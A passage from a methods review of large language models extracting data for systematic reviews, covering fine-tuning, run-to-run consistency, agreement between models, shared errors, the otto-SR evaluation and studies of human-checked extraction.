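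Gemini also did the scoring, comparing each extracted value with the reference and labelling it correct, missing or hallucinated. It was not shown which model had produced the value, which limits the risk of bias towards its own answers. To check the labels, two people independently scored 900 fields without seeing Gemini's labels. They agreed with Gemini on 96.1% of the fields and almost always with each other (kappa 0.987).

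Gemini's scoring error rate of about 4% is larger than the 1.8-point gain from self-review, so that gain could be an artefact if the errors were unevenly distributed. The error rate is far too small to explain the gain from topic-specific prompts. Gemini scored without seeing the trial reports, so its "hallucinated" label covers misattributions as well as fabrications.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning should reduce the same boundary and type errors that guidelines do. It can also teach the model conventions that are in the labels but not in the guidelines, along with the annotators' inconsistencies.

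Hao, Duan and Wang (2026), in *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition*, compared prompting with fine-tuning for identifying who took part in a clinical trial, what treatment they received and what the researchers measured. They used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on abstracts. In one task, the model labelled whole sentences with one of these three elements. In the other, it had to copy out the exact words that name each element.

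The researchers tried three kinds of prompt and fine-tuned the model with the best one, which described the reasoning step by step. Their main fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Training took about two to four hours on one graphics card. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | Element | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
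| Labelling sentences (PubMed-PICO) | Population | 77.1 | 91.7 |
| | Intervention | 70.4 | 87.7 |
| | Outcome | 84.5 | 92.8 |
| Copying exact words (EBM-NLP) | Population | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| | Intervention | 75.2 | 79.3 |
| | Outcome | 65.3 | 74.0 |

Fine-tuning helped much more with labelling sentences than with copying exact words, and it lowered the score for copying the words that describe populations. The fine-tuned model found slightly more of the populations, but more of its answers were wrong. Boundary errors also persisted. In one abstract, the model returned "women" where the reference was "Seventy-eight women".

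In the second task, with prompting alone and no training on the corpus, Llama 3.2 3B averaged a surprisingly high 73.9, slightly above the 73.1 that Hao and colleagues quote for a fully trained BioBERT. They acknowledge that the public test data may have been in Llama's training data. In *Extracting Knowledge From Scientific Texts on Patient-Derived Cancer Models*, Yao, Perova and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of 7.1 for the same model on newly annotated abstracts under exact matching. Their task was harder, with 15 entity types to find at once, but the contrast suggests that 73.9 is a poor guide to performance on new material.

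The cancer models in that study are tumour samples that researchers grow in mice or in the laboratory to test treatments. Three curators labelled details such as diagnosis, treatment and kind of model in 100 abstracts. With definitions and five examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 50.5 under exact matching and 71.4 when any overlap counted as a match.

Llama 3.2 3B improved with a "soft prompt", a list of 30 vectors placed before the input that training adjusts while the model's own parameters stay fixed. After training on about 60 abstracts, F1 rose from 7.1 to 46.7 under exact matching and from 12.0 to 71.8 under relaxed matching. The vectors don't account for all of the gain, because the researchers also changed the task. The trained version labelled each token, as a BERT model does, whereas the prompted one had to rewrite the sentence with tags.

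With soft prompts, Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters scored almost the same, between 45.6 and 46.7. If reading ability were the obstacle, the largest should have done better. The curators' disagreements suggest another explanation, since their exact agreement was only 42 to 62 for 14 of the 15 types. The three experts drew boundaries differently from the same definitions, so including those definitions in a prompt cannot settle the boundaries. One reference answer was "patient-derived tumor xenograft (PDX) models", and leaving out "models" counted as an error. Yao and colleagues resolved such cases by discussion, and a prompted model has no access to their decisions unless they also wrote them down as rules.

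Ye and Mitchell fine-tuned a larger model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. Fine-tuning raised its F1 on the NCBI corpus from 0.724 with ten examples to 0.869, compared with 0.891 for the best BERT model. On BC5CDR, it scored 0.868, compared with 0.940 for BERT. When a full set of labels is available, a large model has no advantage over a small trained one on these tasks.

Prompted models can outperform BERT models when labels are scarce. On MedMentions, a corpus with 21 entity types, Ye and Mitchell let each model use only part of the training data. With 20 labelled abstracts, prompted Mistral scored 0.433 and the best BERT model 0.370. With 100, Mistral scored 0.454 and the BERT model 0.502. The test covered only 40 abstracts, so the exact point at which BERT overtakes Mistral is uncertain, but it seems to come after a few dozen labelled abstracts.

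### Small models trained on a large model's labels

A large model can also label training data for a small one, which would save most of the experts' work. Zhao and Goto had GPT-4o, with reasoning and guidelines, annotate 2,361 recent abstracts with 5,930 relations between chemicals and the diseases they cause. A BERT model trained on these abstracts reached an F1 of 0.646 on BC5CDR's expert labels. The same kind of model reached 0.650 when trained on the corpus's own 500 training abstracts, so GPT-4o's labels worked almost as well as the experts' but required nearly five times as many abstracts.

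The small model was much less accurate than its teacher, GPT-4o, which scored 0.781. On a second task, sorting abstracts by the aspect of cancer they cover, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 0.817 and the one trained on expert labels scored 0.873. Zhao and Goto recommend the method for uses where some errors are acceptable, such as helping readers find documents, but not for adding facts to a database. Experts are also still needed to label the test set, because the scores are measured against their labels.

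### Newer models

Newer models should make fewer reading and reasoning errors, such as picking the wrong sample size from a paper that gives several. Given the same instructions, the reasoning model o3 was almost 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o on Kataoka and colleagues' newer insomnia trials.

Gains on entity names, where conventions matter more, have been smaller. In Hou and colleagues' test, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by only five to eight points. Zhao and Goto used an older model, GPT-4o, with reasoning and guidelines, and it scored 12 points higher than Hou and colleagues' GPT-5 on diseases in the NCBI corpus and 3 points higher on chemicals. The two teams used different prompts and software, so the comparison is rough, but written rules seem to have helped more than a new generation of models.

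Reasoning models are not always better either. In Zhao and Goto's study, OpenAI's o1-mini scored below GPT-4o on every extraction task, including 0.456 against 0.567 on BioRED. o1-mini is a small model, and Zhao and Goto expected larger reasoning models to do better.

GPT-5's performance also depends on the mode it runs in. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compares three modes on data extraction. The automatic and agent modes came close to human performance on plainly stated items, such as age and total sample size, and correctly left absent data blank. They did worse on quantitative results and details of method, and the agent mode sometimes duplicated sample sizes or inferred illnesses that the source paper had not reported. Deep Research, a mode for long searches and reports, extracted only 11% of the outcomes on the extraction form.

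The most recent models in these comparisons are well behind those in use in December 2026.

| Study | Newest model tested | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 31 months |
| Zhao and Goto | o1-mini, September 2024 | 27 months |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 27 months |
| Yao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 27 months |
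| Ye and Mitchell | Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3, March 2025 | 21 months |
| Li and colleagues | Grok-3, April 2025 | 20 months |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, August 2025 | 16 months |

The neuroimaging benchmark and the test by Vivekanantha and colleagues both evaluated GPT-5.2, a newer model, but their scoring rules differ too much for their results to show how much it improved on its predecessors.

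The older models' absolute scores are therefore out of date, and some of the remedies probably are too. A separate reasoning step matters less now that leading models reason before they answer. Naming the outcomes in the prompt should still help even very capable models, because a trial report does not show which of its results a particular review needs.

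## Repeated runs and agreement between models

Better prompts and newer models reduce errors, but they don't show which values are still wrong. A review team with thousands of extracted values and no reference standard needs a way to decide which ones to check. The easiest is to run the extraction again and see which answers change.

The same prompt and paper can produce different text each time because the software picks among several likely tokens. For example, a model that extracts the same three items from a metformin trial three times might give different answers for the same item.

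| Item | Value in the paper | Answers in three runs | What the rerun shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1,000 mg twice daily | Right, right, right | No difference |
| Metformin patients analysed at 24 weeks | 58 | 60, 60, 60 | No difference, although every answer is wrong |
| Fall in HbA1c at 24 weeks | 1.4 | 1.4, 1.1, 1.4 | A difference |

Only the third item stands out. The model reports the number of patients as consistently as the dose, because it uses the number randomised every time.

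### How much answers change

Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) measured consistency and accuracy separately in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*. Their pipeline at the UK Health Security Agency used Llama 3 70B to extract data from studies of COVID-19 measures such as testing and lockdowns. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, almost to zero and extracted 116 fields ten times each.

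On average, 7.1 of the ten answers were identical. The average was 9.4 for study design but only 5.5 for outcomes. All ten answers were identical for 41% of the fields. In some of the other fields, the answers differed only in wording, which would not matter to a reviewer.

Consistency across runs did not guarantee accuracy. For the two randomised trials in the sample, the pipeline described each control group the same way in all ten runs, but neither description was fully accurate, and one was a major error.

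Judgements about study quality vary between runs too. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports that GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of 1,019 assessments. The share ranged from 32% to 90% depending on the question. Taking the most common of the five ratings barely improved the results.

Results vary much less between runs when the source states its facts in a regular form. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, only 14 of 840 values changed in meaning on a second run. By contrast, Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, cite a fall in reproducibility from 94.1% to 77.2% when papers did not report the item. A value that changes between runs may therefore be invented.

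### Seven models, five runs each

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, August 2026) is the most detailed test of repeated extraction. Its reference data came from a 2006 review, led by Niederer, that collected measurements of how tightly calcium binds to troponin C, a heart muscle protein. The researchers gave seven models an expert's prompt and 18 of the original papers, one paper at a time, and repeated every extraction five times. They used the browser versions of the models, as most scientists do.

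The 18 papers contained 39 measurements. For each measurement, a model had to report the species, temperature, protein preparation, measurement method, magnesium concentration and two constants that express the affinity. The preparation is the form in which the experimenters studied the protein, for example inside muscle fibres.

| Model | Lowest run | Highest run | Average | Majority of five runs |
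|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9% | 91.9% | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5% | 93.0% | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 95.2% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

In the last column, a field counts as right if at least three of the five runs were right. This raised the scores of the least consistent models most. Kimi gained more than six points over its average run, while Gemini gained nothing. An evaluator who saw only Kimi's best run would have ranked it beside GPT-5.5, although Kimi's other four runs were all about 15 points lower.

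Across the seven models, 76.4% of items were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. The three leading models were right every time on 87.7% of items, and the other four on 67.9%.

These figures also show how much a rerun can miss. The average error rate in a single run was about 11%, so the 4.4% of items that were always wrong account for two-fifths of the errors. The changeable items were wrong about a third of the time. (An item can be wrong in five different ways, so a rerun would still draw attention to some of the 4.4%.)

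Models extracted the two affinity constants correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the protein preparation in only 80.7%. The first two figures probably exclude measurements that a model missed altogether. When those are counted as wrong, average accuracy on the constants is about 95%.

None of these scores penalises extra rows. For every measurement in the reference data, GPT-5.5 returned 2.7 extra rows and Kimi returned 3.6. The extra values came from the papers but did not answer the question, so someone would have to filter them out.

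Models sometimes scored very differently on the same paper. On a paper from 1987, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% over its five runs and Kimi scored 94.3%. On another from the same year, Gemini scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The oldest papers used terms that have since changed. Two were available only as images, and the text-recognition software garbled their exponents. Opus failed in the same way in all five runs on the first paper, so comparing it with a second model would have been far more useful than a sixth run.

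### Errors in the reference data

The models' answers also helped reveal mistakes in the published data. On a few items, almost all the models differed from the reference. Romanov and colleagues rechecked the papers and found a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements. They corrected the reference before scoring.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes the same effect on a multiple-choice test. At least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to seven questions, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

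Corrections of this kind can only raise the models' scores, because nobody has a reason to check a wrong reference value when the models make the same mistake. A fairer procedure would also recheck some items where the models and the reference agree.

### Prompts and papers that the models found themselves

Romanov and colleagues next asked each model to write its own prompt. Each model searched for advice on prompting and for the terms used in the field, drafted three prompts and merged them into one. The researchers tested the merged prompts on eight of the papers.

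Every model was less accurate than it had been with the expert's prompt. GPT-5.5 fell from 95.6% to 90.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 4.8 percentage points, while Gemini fell by 32.5 points after failing to carry out the searches. The largest average loss, 27.5 points, was on the measurement method, for which the expert had written more explicit instructions. How closely a prompt resembled the expert's was a poor predictor of accuracy across the seven models.

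GPT-5.5's five runs with its own prompt scored between 90.1% and 90.7%. They were more consistent than its runs with the expert's prompt but about five points less accurate. A missing instruction affects every run equally, so consistent scores don't show whether the prompt is complete.

In a third test, the models also had to find the papers, using their research modes. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding an average of 53.7% of the 19 papers the 2006 review was based on, with individual runs ranging from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. Qwen fabricated 27 of the 60 papers it cited and GLM-5.2 fabricated 20 of 69, while the other five systems fabricated none. Paywalls may explain why the models missed some papers.

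The best system's accuracy on the extracted fields, pooled over five runs, was only 39.9%. When a system found a measurement and reported its affinity, the value was usually within a factor of two of the reference, so most of the lost accuracy came from the search. These research modes are not adequate for a review that depends on finding every relevant study.

### Split answers as a warning

For their second data set, Romanov and colleagues used ten papers on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. Seven models and two reviewers with doctoral-level training judged, yes or no, whether each paper followed 23 reporting recommendations. The reviewers agreed on only 79.1% of the judgements, so the researchers tested the models' reruns on the judgements where the reviewers agreed.

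| How a model's five answers split | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

When five answers split 3–2, the majority answer is barely more reliable than a coin toss, and even one differing answer in five is a strong sign that the majority may be wrong. A reviewer with limited time should check the split answers first.

Models gave the same answer five times in roughly 85% of cases, and 6.8% of those answers were wrong. These unanimous errors came to nearly six per hundred judgements, about half of all errors, so checking only the split answers would have missed them.

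Disagreement between repeated runs can be a much weaker warning of error on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. On 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1 (2025) gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 runs, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about equally accurate, so a more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. Copying a number from a paper is easier than answering these questions, so the 48% error rate does not carry over to extraction.

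Romanov and colleagues also compared repeated runs of one model with single runs of different models. The majority vote from five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for one run each of three models and 93.3% for one run each of five models. Repeating a model can only reduce errors that vary between runs, whereas a different model may be right where the first is always wrong.

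### Comparing two models

In *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews*, Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in place of the usual two reviewers. On 17 reports of cancer and other trials, the two models gave matching answers for 342 items and different answers for 49. The matching answers were 94% accurate. Where the answers differed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

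Those models are obsolete, but the calculation still applies. If a person had resolved all 49 disagreements correctly, about 20 of the matching answers would still have been wrong, or 5% of all answers.

Khan and colleagues also showed each model the other's answer and asked for a critique. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 answers where they had differed, and 76% of those 25 were correct. This left a person about half as many differences to resolve, but it also added about six wrong answers to the agreed ones, which a person checking only the differences would miss.

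Vivekanantha and colleagues ran both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on their knee surgery studies. They report that at least one model was fully correct on 365 of the 384 fields (95.1%). However, the counts in their results tables add up to 339 (88.3%), as do the totals for the six groups of fields.

Even the lower figure overstates how useful the method is, because a user cannot see which of two different answers is right. In 24 fields, one model was fully correct and the other was not, so a comparison could have led a reviewer to the right value. In 43 fields, both models were graded "incorrect" (15 fields) or both "partially correct" (28 fields). The researchers do not report how often the two incorrect answers were identical, so it is unclear how many of those 15 errors a comparison would have exposed. Two partially correct answers can also match if both models leave out the same range.

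### Four models on the neuroimaging papers

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, re-examined the four models' answers from the neuroimaging benchmark. This time, three reviewers also judged, for every variable, whether the answer had the same meaning as the reference. By that standard, the models' accuracy was 80.5% to 83.4%, which is 26 to 34 percentage points higher than under exact matching. Most of the apparent errors in the benchmark were therefore differences in form, as were most of the differences between the models.

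| Answers from the four models | Items | Most common answer right, exact match | Most common answer right, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three the same | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two the same, the others different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

On another 88 items the models split into two pairs, and on 345 all four answers differed. In 96.2% of those 345, at least one answer had the same meaning as the reference, so a person could usually have picked the right one from the four. Software that compares answers as text will flag many disagreements that are only differences in wording.

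Unanimous answers were much less reliable for more complex variables. Under exact matching, they were right for 96.6% of simple items, such as the year, 73.2% of medium ones and 38.1% of complex ones. The last figure comes from only 21 items, because the four models almost never gave the same answer on a complex variable. Sanlier and colleagues do not report these figures for matching by meaning.

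They estimate that accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking those with three votes would cut reviewers' work by about 59%. They assumed, without timing reviewers, that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review. This approach would accept the 4.7% of unanimous answers that were wrong in meaning. Accepting only unanimous answers on simple variables would cover 26% of the items, with an error rate of 3.4% even under exact matching.

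The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Agreement among the four models, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.376, and it fell to 0.304 when the researchers added the expert answers as a fifth rater. Sanlier and colleagues take this as a sign of shared errors. But part of the drop is not due to errors, because on some variables the models all used a label that differed in form from the experts'.

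### Why shared errors stay hidden

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, gives a simple explanation of what agreement cannot detect. Each model's answer is the true value plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own:

Answer A = true value + shared error + A's own error

Answer B = true value + shared error + B's own error

Subtracting one from the other removes both the true value and the shared error:

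Answer A − answer B = A's own error − B's own error

Suppose the software that converts the metformin paper to text drops the footnote giving the number of patients analysed, 58, and two models both answer 60. Both answers contain the shared error of 2, and neither model adds an error of its own, so the difference between the answers is 0. It would still be 0 if the shared error were 20.

Gun tested this on the annual reports of US companies, using four models to find limits that lenders impose on borrowers, such as a maximum level of debt. Gun gave all four the same passages and instructions, then changed one rule for all of them so that loan contracts attached to a report also counted. The share of reports in which each model found a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but measuring only disagreement would have missed this effect, because disagreement between any two models changed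 by at most 0.3 points.

Gun also had other models read a sample of complete reports. Of 220 reports in which all four original models had found no limit, 16 contained one, or about 5% of all such reports after weighting. All 16 misses were due to something the four models shared, such as the selection of passages or the kinds of clause the prompt asked for. Overall, all four models missed the limit in about one in eight reports that had one. The models that read the complete reports could have missed limits too, so the real number could be higher.

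Financial reports differ greatly from clinical trials, but the causes of shared errors are similar. The four models in the neuroimaging benchmark all read the same converted text, so if the conversion blurs a merged table heading, every model can report the same swapped value.

### How much a second model can catch

Models can also share errors because they have learned from similar data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models are both wrong in terms of their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

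P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, the result depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 100% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations between 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. When they read the judgements from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, that difference would lower the chance of a joint error only from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the tests, mixing families made almost no difference to how often both models accepted a false statement. A more accurate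 second model is therefore a better choice than one picked only because another company made it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. More accurate models make fewer errors, but comparing their answers reveals a smaller share of those errors.

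Two wrong answers in a yes-or-no field always match, but a number can be wrong in many ways, so two models that misread it independently will rarely agree. When they give the same wrong number, the errors usually have a shared cause. For both types of field, voting is limited by the items that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that if all the models are wrong on the same 4% of items, no method of choosing among their answers can be more than 96% accurate.

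### Measuring the error among agreed answers

Some systems nevertheless treat agreement as proof that a value is correct. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts each value several times, discards those that appear only once or twice because they are likely hallucinations, and often accepts the most consistent ones without further checks. In Romanov and colleagues' test, answers that changed between runs were right about two-thirds of the time, so discarding values that appear in only some runs would omit correct ones, while items that were wrong in every run could be accepted. *Beyond human gold standards* makes a similar case for agreement among several models and proposes that it can replace human reviewers for most abstracts, though abstracts are easier to extract from than full papers.

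The only way to estimate how many of the answers that models or runs agree on are wrong is to check a random sample against the papers. The sample must be fairly large. If the true error rate is 3%, a check of 100 answers has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. Finding no errors in 100 answers therefore rules out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

The sample also has to cover each kind of field separately. Only 21 of the 910 unanimous answers in Sanlier and colleagues' study concerned complex variables, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, too few to estimate their error rate. The sample should also include items that all the models marked "not reported". Sanlier and colleagues left out eight such items, and all the errors that Gun found among unanimous negatives were omissions.

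## Models, human extractors and humans who check models

A team can estimate how many errors remain in its data by checking a random sample. Reducing that number depends on who extracts the data and who checks it, and most published tests cover one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Errors that reach the review |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model's answers go straight into the review | All of the model's errors |
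| People alone | People extract the data, and often a second person extracts or checks it too | Human errors that the team did not notice |
| Checked model | The model extracts, and a person compares its answers with the paper | Model errors that the checker misses, and any that the checker adds |

Evidence about models working alone, human extractors or humans checking models applies only to the arrangement studied. For example, a model that is 90% accurate alone could reach 99% with a careful checker, or stay at 90% with one who approves everything. A less accurate model could even produce a better first draft than a more accurate one if its mistakes are easier to spot.

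Human-only extraction also takes several forms. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Teams short of time or money may instead have one person extract the data and another verify them.

### The case that models already extract better

The best evidence that a model alone beats people comes from otto-SR, a system that selects the papers for a systematic review and extracts their data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared its extraction with that of graduate-level researchers on 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven published reviews. otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers 79.7%, so the researchers made almost three times as many errors.

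The argument from this result to a general claim about models has three premises:

1. The researchers in the test extract data about as well as the people who do it for real reviews.
2. The reference standard is correct, or its mistakes do not favour either side.
3. The model's errors are no more harmful than the human ones.
4. Therefore, models extract data better than the people who now do it.

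The case is serious because the test was far larger than the earlier comparisons that Clark and colleagues collected, which used 10 to 30 papers each, and the human error rate of 20% is believable. Horton and colleagues' single extractors had about a quarter of items wrong or missing. otto-SR's summary page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, lists o3-mini as the model that extracted the data. That model is old by late 2026, so a current one might do better still. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao described the system's performance as "superhuman".

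However, the researchers in the test may have been weaker than a real review team. The preprint's abstract first described the human side as "traditional dual human workflows" and, after revision, as "graduate-level human researchers". In six real reviews that Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) followed for *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, people working without AI were 89.0% accurate. If the researchers in otto-SR's test had been as accurate, its lead would have shrunk from 13.4 points to 4.1. This comparison is rough because the forms were very different, with about nine data points per study in otto-SR's test and about 148 in the six reviews.

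The reference standard is harder to judge. Cao and colleagues created it by having blinded adjudicators check the data that the original reviewers extracted. Adjudication removes some of the original reviewers' mistakes, and blinding limits favouritism, but the procedure could still favour the model. Suppose the adjudicators looked only at items where otto-SR differed from the original review. If the original reviewers got 30 of 1,000 fields wrong and otto-SR made ten of the same mistakes, those ten would stay in the standard. A researcher who read the paper correctly would be marked wrong on all ten, and otto-SR would be marked right. That would shift the comparison by two percentage points, far less than the gap.

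Defensible choices, like those Carroll and colleagues found in the hip-replacement reviews, could matter more. If adjudicators changed the standard to match a reasonable choice by the model, a researcher who had made the other choice would be marked wrong.

The scoring is another weak point, because the evaluation used a language model as the judge, as *meta-pipe* notes. Oami and colleagues raise the same concern about several extraction studies that relied on language models to assess their own outputs. Such a judge might prefer answers worded the way a model would word them. On the neuroimaging papers, scoring by meaning instead of exact text raised the models' accuracy by 26 to 34 points, so the way wording is scored can change accuracy by more than the gap between otto-SR and the researchers.

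Differences in the severity of errors are less likely to reverse the result. A wrong publication year and a wrong number of deaths lower accuracy equally. In 1,000 fields, otto-SR would make 69 errors and the researchers 203, so otto-SR's errors would have to be about three times as harmful on average to do as much damage. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, 28% of the errors were major when a person checked the model's work and 25% when people worked alone. Unchecked output may contain a larger share of major errors, but probably not three times as large.

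The test therefore supports only the narrower claim that a model with suitable instructions can beat graduate-level researchers on short forms. Models have done less well in other tests of unchecked output. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, average accuracy was 72.9%, and about a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that half of the items extracted by Elicit, a commercial research tool, either partly matched a human reviewer's or deviated from them.

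Justin Clark of Bond University also objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review", in a *Nature* report excerpted by Price (2025) in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*. The revised preprint adds a third task, judging the risk of bias in 345 studies. Otto-SR's agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement. Outsiders have had little chance to test these results. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, written by a health librarian who could not assess the system without access to it, describes it as still unreleased in 2026.

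### When Cochrane reviews were redone

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64, and it wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance.

These changed results are evidence of how a model performs when people check its output. The revised abstract states that, before the meta-analyses, two people verified the studies the system selected and the data it extracted. The earlier abstract credited the changes to otto-SR alone and did not mention this step. It also put the saving at 12 work-years, which assumes one year of work per review, as *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out.

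The new analyses included many more studies, which could explain all of the changes without any improvement in extraction. Suppose a meta-analysis finds a difference of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.11. Its 95% confidence interval is −0.02 to 0.42, which includes zero, so the result is not significant. If the number of equally large studies rises from 64 to 114 and the difference stays at 0.20, the standard error falls to about 0.08 and the interval becomes 0.04 to 0.36. The result is now significant even if the original reviewers copied every number correctly. To measure the effect of extraction, researchers would have to rerun the original meta-analyses on the same studies with only the extracted values changed.

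### A person checking Claude in six real reviews

Gartlehner had earlier tested Claude 2 on ten drug trials, and it made few errors. Gartlehner's slides list the test's limits. Data scientists were involved, the trials were well reported, and only three items were missing from the papers, too few to show how often Claude would invent a value for missing data. The test also did not show how Claude would fit into a review team's work.

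The next study, in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, addressed that question by testing extraction methods inside reviews that were already under way, a design called a study within reviews. Six teams extracted 9,341 data elements from 63 studies in two ways. In one, Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which process had produced each answer.

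| Measure | Claude, checked by a person | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| All errors | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The checked model made fewer errors overall, and the confidence intervals for the two error rates do not overlap (8.4% to 9.6% and 10.4% to 11.7%). The intervals for major errors do overlap, so the study does not show a clear difference in those. The checked model had about three fewer errors per study, but each process left about four major errors per study. A 2026 protocol for a similar comparison defines a major error as one that would lead to inaccurate conclusions if left uncorrected, such as fabricated data or data recorded under the wrong group.

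The clearer benefit was time saved, a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. Other tests also showed savings. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a person took 36 minutes to extract data from each paper by hand, while the model took 27 seconds and a person took 13 minutes to review its work.

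The two processes gave the same answer for only 77.2% of the elements. Their error rates add up to 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the elements, or about 260, they must have given different answers that were both acceptable. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether answers agreed and how serious an error was required subjective judgement.

Precision of 99% shows that wrong values were rare only if the researchers counted them as false positives. The 2026 protocol's formulas count a wrong value as a false negative, which lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged. If Gartlehner and colleagues used the same rule, their precision shows mainly that neither process often filled in data that the paper lacked.

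The study had no group in which Claude's output went unchecked, so it cannot show how much the checkers contributed or whether Claude alone would have matched the human teams. It does show that, in reviews of treatments, a model whose output people check can replace the usual process at about the same quality, though the models it tested are now old.

### ChatGPT as a second reader

A model can also work alongside a human extractor, with someone comparing the two sets of answers. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT-4o was accurate enough for this role, using 11 randomly chosen papers from their own review of exercise programmes to prevent falls. The reference standard was the data that two people had already extracted independently and then agreed on.

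Jensen and colleagues set their thresholds in advance. To replace a single reviewer, ChatGPT had to answer every question correctly and without unnecessary information. To serve as a second reviewer, it had to get at least 80% right with less than 10% false answers. Two researchers each asked ChatGPT the same 22 questions about every paper, for 484 answers in all.

Of these, 447 (92.4%) were correct, 25 (5.2%) were false and the other 12 were incomplete or missing. An answer could count as correct even if it included extra false information, provided it answered the question. The two researchers who had entered the questions also graded the answers.

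False answers were more common when the paper did not report the item, even though the researchers had worded the prompts to make ChatGPT flag missing data. For example, they asked whether a study had collected data on falls in the laboratory before asking how. The two sessions also agreed less often on unreported items.

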